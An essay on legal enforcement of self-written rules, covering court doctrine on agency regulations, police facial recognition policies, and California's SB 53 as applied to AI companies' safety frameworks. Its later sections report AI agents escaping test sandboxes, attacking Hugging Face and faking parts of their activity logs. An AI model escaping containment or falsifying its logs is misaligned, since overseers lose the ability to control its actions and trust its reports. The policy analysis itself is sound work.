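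SaferAI gave low scores to companies with weak frameworks but did not score those eight companies, because they had no framework to assess. If the twelve published frameworks averaged 20 percent, for example, counting the other eight companies as zeros would lower the average to 12 percent.

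## When outsiders can enforce a self-written rule

The eight companies that broke their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework faced no penalty, because the promise was voluntary and nobody could fine them. Outside enforcement means that a court, regulator or legislature can impose a consequence when an institution breaks a rule it wrote itself. A court may hold the institution to a regulation it has issued, the institution may sign a settlement that a judge can enforce, or a statute may require it to follow whatever policy it publishes.

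### Regulations that bind their author

American courts often hold federal agencies to their own regulations, even when no statute required the agencies to write them. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Accardi faced deportation and had asked the government to suspend it. The Attorney General had the final say over deportations but had issued a regulation that left such requests to the discretion of the Board of Immigration Appeals. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had then issued a confidential list of "unsavory characters" with Accardi's name on it, in effect telling the Board what to decide.

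The Court ruled that the Attorney General could not sidestep the Board or dictate its decision while the regulation was in force. The doctrine entitled Accardi only to the procedure that the regulation promised, not to a favorable decision. He won a hearing on whether the Attorney General had interfered, but lost when the trial judge found that the Board's members had made up their own minds. The Supreme Court upheld that finding in 1955.

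The doctrine also binds an agency only until the agency changes its rule. In 1957 the Court overturned a diplomat's dismissal because the Secretary of State had ignored his department's own procedures, which he could not do "so long as the Regulations remained unchanged". The doctrine therefore makes it harder for an agency to break its rule, but no harder to amend it.

Courts do not enforce every internal rule, and an agency has more freedom to relax rules that merely help it organise its work. Someone who wants to enforce a rule generally needs one that protects them and a way to get into court. These conditions are easier to meet in a deportation case than in a weapons review. The Pentagon's senior review protects American troops and foreign civilians, but a civilian injured abroad by an unreviewed weapon would have great difficulty getting an American court to hear the case. Congress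 receives only a notice when officials waive the review.

### The recordings in *Caceres*

An Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rule required agents to get Justice Department approval before secretly recording a face-to-face conversation with a taxpayer. If they had less than 48 hours to get it, senior IRS officials could give emergency approval instead.

In January 1975 a taxpayer named Caceres offered an IRS agent $500 for a favourable audit, with another $500 to follow. The agent wore a hidden transmitter to meetings on January 31 and February 6. The Justice Department had not yet approved the recordings, so the IRS relied on emergency approval. Two lower courts found that the government's own scheduling had created the only emergency, and excluded both recordings from his bribery trial.

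The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them by seven votes to two in *United States v. Caceres* (1979). Neither the Constitution nor any statute required the IRS to have these rules. Caceres had not relied on them, since he did not know anyone was recording him. The officials had acted in good faith, and the Justice Department would certainly have approved the recordings if the request had reached it sooner. The Court held only that a judge did not have to exclude the evidence when the IRS broke its rules, not that the IRS was free to ignore them.

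The majority also worried that if courts punished every breach, agencies might write "fewer and less protective regulations", since they can stop writing their own rules. The Court preferred good rules with occasional mistakes to no rules, or to rules in "a mere precatory form", meaning rules worded as requests. It quoted a 1951 book warning that agencies might write procedures too vague for anyone to prove a violation.

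Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in his dissent that this approach would in practice turn mandatory rules into advice. The people who discover that investigators broke a rule are mostly criminal defendants, and they can almost never show that they planned their conduct around an agency's manual. If they cannot use the breach at trial, probably nobody will do anything about it.

The majority pointed out that the IRS could discipline or dismiss employees who knowingly broke the rules. But Marshall described Senate hearings from the 1960s that showed supervisors had condoned illegal wiretaps while senior officials were unaware of widespread violations. The IRS adopted its stricter rules in response to those hearings.

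This history also weakens the majority's prediction. The IRS could not easily have dropped its rules in 1979, because Congress had pressed for them and the Attorney General had since required all federal departments to get the same approval. An institution is much more likely to abandon a rule if it wrote the rule voluntarily and nobody is in a position to object.

Courts still use this reasoning, and a federal appeals court quoted the Supreme Court's worry when it decided *United States v. Ani* in 1998. Suppose a federal agency tells its agents to corroborate every face match, and an agent skips this step but finds stolen goods when he arrests the suspect. Under *Caceres*, the breach of policy alone would probably not keep the goods out of the trial. The suspect would have to show that the arrest also violated the Constitution or a statute, for example because the face match alone was not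 enough evidence to justify it.

### A search run through the fire department

A New York criminal court went further in 2025, at least in its criticism of the police. According to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*, detectives wanted to identify a pro-Palestinian protester accused of throwing a rock at a pro-Israeli one at Columbia University. NYPD policy allowed facial recognition searches only of arrest and parole photos. A city fire marshal ran the protester's picture through Clearview AI instead, and police used the results to identify Zuhdi Ahmed, a 21-year-old student, from photos of events such as his high school graduation.

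Emails between the detective and the marshal showed the arrangement. After the arrest, the marshal wrote, "Good work. Glad you grabbed him." Judge Valentina Morales found that the investigation "clearly" violated the NYPD's policy, and the court dismissed the case.

The prosecution may have ended for a reason other than the breach of policy. Morales also found that the fire department had used its own police powers in the investigation, which could matter under New York's rules on which agencies' records prosecutors must give to the defence. But the written policy still helped Ahmed, because it gave the judge a definite standard for criticising the search. A policy that merely required detectives to use suitable photo collections would have been much harder to apply.

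Even a dismissal that was based on the breach would do nothing about searches that never lead to a charge. A dismissal also doesn't by itself penalise the detective or the marshal, so it gives them less reason to follow the rule next time than discipline would.

### Detroit's settlement

Detroit police wrote a facial recognition policy in 2019 that limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions and prohibited arrests based solely on a match. The policy did not prevent the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in 2023.

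In June 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had also wrongly arrested. It paid him $300,000 and accepted new duties:

- Police may not arrest someone based only on a face match, or only on a match and a photo lineup that followed from it.
- They may not put a person in a lineup because of a match unless independent and reliable evidence links that person to the crime.
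- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit its cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, so until at least 2028 the department cannot cancel these duties by rewriting its policy. If the department breaks the agreement, Williams can return to that court without proving a new wrongful arrest. Other people the police wrongly arrest are not parties to the settlement, so they would generally have to bring their own lawsuits.

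The number of searches fell sharply, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*:

| Year | Searches by Detroit police | Change from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 136 | |
| 2023 | 100 | |
| 2024 | 28 | −72% |
| 2025 | 9 | −91% |

The settlement cannot explain the whole fall in searches, because much of it came earlier. At their 2023 pace, police would have run about 50 searches by the settlement at the end of June 2024, but they ran only 28 in the entire year. Woodruff's lawsuit and the publicity around it are a likely cause of the earlier fall, and the police chief had announced tighter rules on lineups in August 2023.

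Detroit police also stopped spending money on facial recognition after 2022 and can borrow the Michigan State Police's system. Needing another agency's software may have discouraged some searches. It also makes the count less reliable, because a search that a detective informally asked a state officer to run might not be included. But there were still 100 searches in 2023, so the end of spending did not by itself bring searches close to zero.

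A comparison with similar cities that had no settlement would help to separate these causes. For now, the figures are consistent with lawsuits having changed the department's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of the effect of this agreement in particular. They also do not show whether officers corroborated the matches they did get, which the agreement was mainly meant to ensure. A department that ran only nine searches would still have broken the agreement if it made an uncorroborated arrest after one of them.

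It is unknown how many more crimes went unsolved because police ran fewer searches. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced an investigative lead. At that rate, the 91 searches that police no longer ran would have produced about ten leads a year, though nine searches are far too few for a reliable estimate. Those leads might have solved a murder or pointed to another innocent person. A member of the city's Board of Police Commissioners welcomed the drop in searches because she considers the technology a last resort. Her reaction is reasonable if detectives are finding the same suspects by other means, which someone should check.

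### California's SB 53

California applied a similar idea to AI companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, makes them publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

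Each company's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds to that risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident involving certain dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

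The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework, though the Act excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

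This is a partial version of enforced self-regulation, since the state can punish a breach but doesn't have to approve the rules. A company could weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish its reasons three weeks later without breaking the Act. Those reasons couldn't be misleading, so the change could still embarrass the company. But people who wanted to object might not learn of it until after the release.

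The penalty is also small for companies of this size. A developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum penalty for one violation. The Act does not specify how to count violations, so a court might, for example, count each day of non-compliance separately. The publicity and expense of a lawsuit by the state would probably worry a company more than the fine.

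A federal contract can override the Act where the two strictly conflict. A company supplying a model to the Pentagon might therefore escape some of its duties under state law if the contract required something its framework forbade.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its framework came in the Act's second month. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework.

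The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework. The group argued that a "high" cybersecurity rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

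OpenAI replied that it had complied with SB 53. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Tests and its own experts had indicated that the model lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

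The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public tests of how well AI completes tasks on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. The group also argued that a company that finds its own rule unclear should fix it before releasing a model, not on the same day. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not think the rule was unclear.

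OpenAI's reading may have been what its staff intended, but intention is a poor test for a public promise because outsiders can rely only on the published words. If a company can explain afterward what those words meant, it has much of the freedom it would have if it could amend them. The good-faith exception in SB 53 does not settle the matter either, because it covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework.

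In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which gives that party a reason to be precise. SB 53 contains no such rule, and judges tend to be reluctant to impose penalties under an unclear text, so a company may benefit from writing its own rules vaguely.

The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. By early December 2026, it had announced no penalty or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex. The office may have found no violation, or it may have decided the case was too small or too uncertain to bring. The Midas Project cannot take the question to court itself.

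### A lawsuit under older laws

California did sue OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a different matter. The suit concerns the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and other incidents in which the company lost control of its AI agents during testing. The California Attorney General's Office bases its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on SB 53.

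OpenAI's own rules still matter to the case. The state alleges that the company assured the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court agrees that those assurances misled people, OpenAI could be liable for promises outside its safety framework. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the company thinks it is being unfairly singled out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI says it takes its models' misaligned behaviour seriously and has cooperated with the Attorney General.

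One reason to use older laws is that SB 53 covers few incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The exclusion may be narrower than that. The Act also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It exempts deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. METR found in an independent report that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. A court could decide that the faked logs were reportable, though the state would still have to prove the higher risk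 of catastrophe.

Unlike a watchdog group, the Attorney General can also demand evidence. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the complaint accuses the company of supplying mostly public material and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents. The power to demand records is therefore less useful if a company can delay handing them over for months.

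### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will also require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Amendments brought it much closer to California's Act, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it must still obey the Act.

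| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | In use; fines under the AI Act possible since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
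| Who enforces it | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |

The maximum European fine grows with a company's revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is $600 million, which could outweigh the benefit of releasing a model a few weeks early. The Commission also has more information, because companies that sign the code must send it their frameworks and any updates. But it fines companies for violating the AI Act, so it would have to show that a company violated the Act by breaking a promise in its framework.

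### Do enforceable promises become weaker?

The worry in *Caceres* applies to companies as well as government agencies. If the state can fine a company for breaking its promises, the company's lawyers will want it to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 demands little, since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

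Anthropic's response to the Act lends some support to this worry. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Act's requirements and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as its voluntary policy, which it said could go beyond what the law required. The pause commitment it removed two months later was therefore in the RSP, not in the framework it had written for the state.

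This arrangement lets Anthropic set itself ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it falls short. But readers now have to check which document contains a promise to know whether the state can enforce it. California might argue that the RSP also fits the Act's broad definition of a framework. Even if that argument failed, a materially misleading statement in the RSP about catastrophic risk could still violate the Act.

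It is harder to show that enforcement caused companies to weaken their promises. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made their safeguards depend partly on competitors by April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53. Competition was already giving these companies a reason to promise less, and when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it blamed its competitors' behaviour, not the threat of fines.

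The Supreme Court also had little evidence. It cited a book but gave no example of an agency that had abandoned its rules after a court enforced them, and it did not suggest that the IRS would have abandoned its rules if the recordings had been excluded.

A weaker promise can be better if the company keeps it more often. Suppose a voluntary rule calls for 10 units of caution, but when caution is costly, the company follows the rule only 40 percent of the time and otherwise takes no precautions. In those costly cases, the rule delivers an average of 4 units. An enforceable rule that calls for 6 units, and that the company follows 90 percent of the time in those cases, delivers 5.4. But if the threat of a fine leads the company to promise only 2 units, even perfect compliance delivers less than the voluntary rule did.

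A law can prevent that last outcome by setting a minimum for what the rule must contain. In the example, if the law required at least 5 units and the company complied 90 percent of the time, it would deliver at least 4.5 units, whatever its lawyers preferred. The company would still write the details and could promise more.

SB 53 specifies which topics a framework must cover but sets almost no minimum for how strict it must be. A company must describe its approach to safeguards, so a statement that it will consider suitable measures might be enough. The EU code requires more of companies that sign it. They must address four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also define in advance how much risk they will accept, and they may proceed only if a model stays within those limits. Each company still chooses its own limits, but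 regulators can ask why it set them so high.

Writing a stricter minimum is difficult when the technology changes quickly. Lawmakers might require a test that is useless a year later, or one that only the largest companies can afford. Stricter rules also face political resistance. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Duball reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that companies have begun adopting a new self-regulatory safety framework set out by President Trump.

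### When vagueness itself breaks the law

Institutions may write vague rules to avoid enforcement, and an English case shows how courts can deal with this. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition near him in Cardiff, on shoppers in December 2017 and on people outside a defence exhibition in March 2018.

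Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the police may interfere with someone's private life only "in accordance with the law". A force's published policies can help meet this standard, but only if they limit officers' discretion clearly enough. The Court of Appeal found that the South Wales policies left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watch list and where to place the cameras. One category on the list, people about whom the police wanted intelligence, could include almost anyone.

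The court also found that the force had not properly assessed the effects on privacy or done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But it rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was out of proportion to its benefits. It declared the past use unlawful without banning the technology, and the force later resumed live scanning under revised policies.

In South Wales, the police's conduct was unlawful partly because their rules were vague, so the force had to write clearer ones to keep using the technology. This is the reverse of the incentive that worried the Supreme Court in *Caceres*.

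However, the ruling requires clear rules more than strict ones. A policy that let police scan every shopping street every Saturday for anyone with an unpaid fine would be precise, though a court might still find it disproportionate. The principle also depends on the technology affecting someone's rights, so it helps people whose faces the police scan but would not easily extend to an AI company's promise to pause training, which protects the public in general.

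Legislators could write a similar rule for AI companies. They could amend SB 53 to require courts to read an ambiguous framework in the stricter sense, so that a company in OpenAI's position in February would have had to clarify its wording before releasing the model. They could also require companies to publish a weaker framework 30 days before it takes effect instead of up to 30 days afterwards. Neither change would require lawmakers to know which safety tests work.
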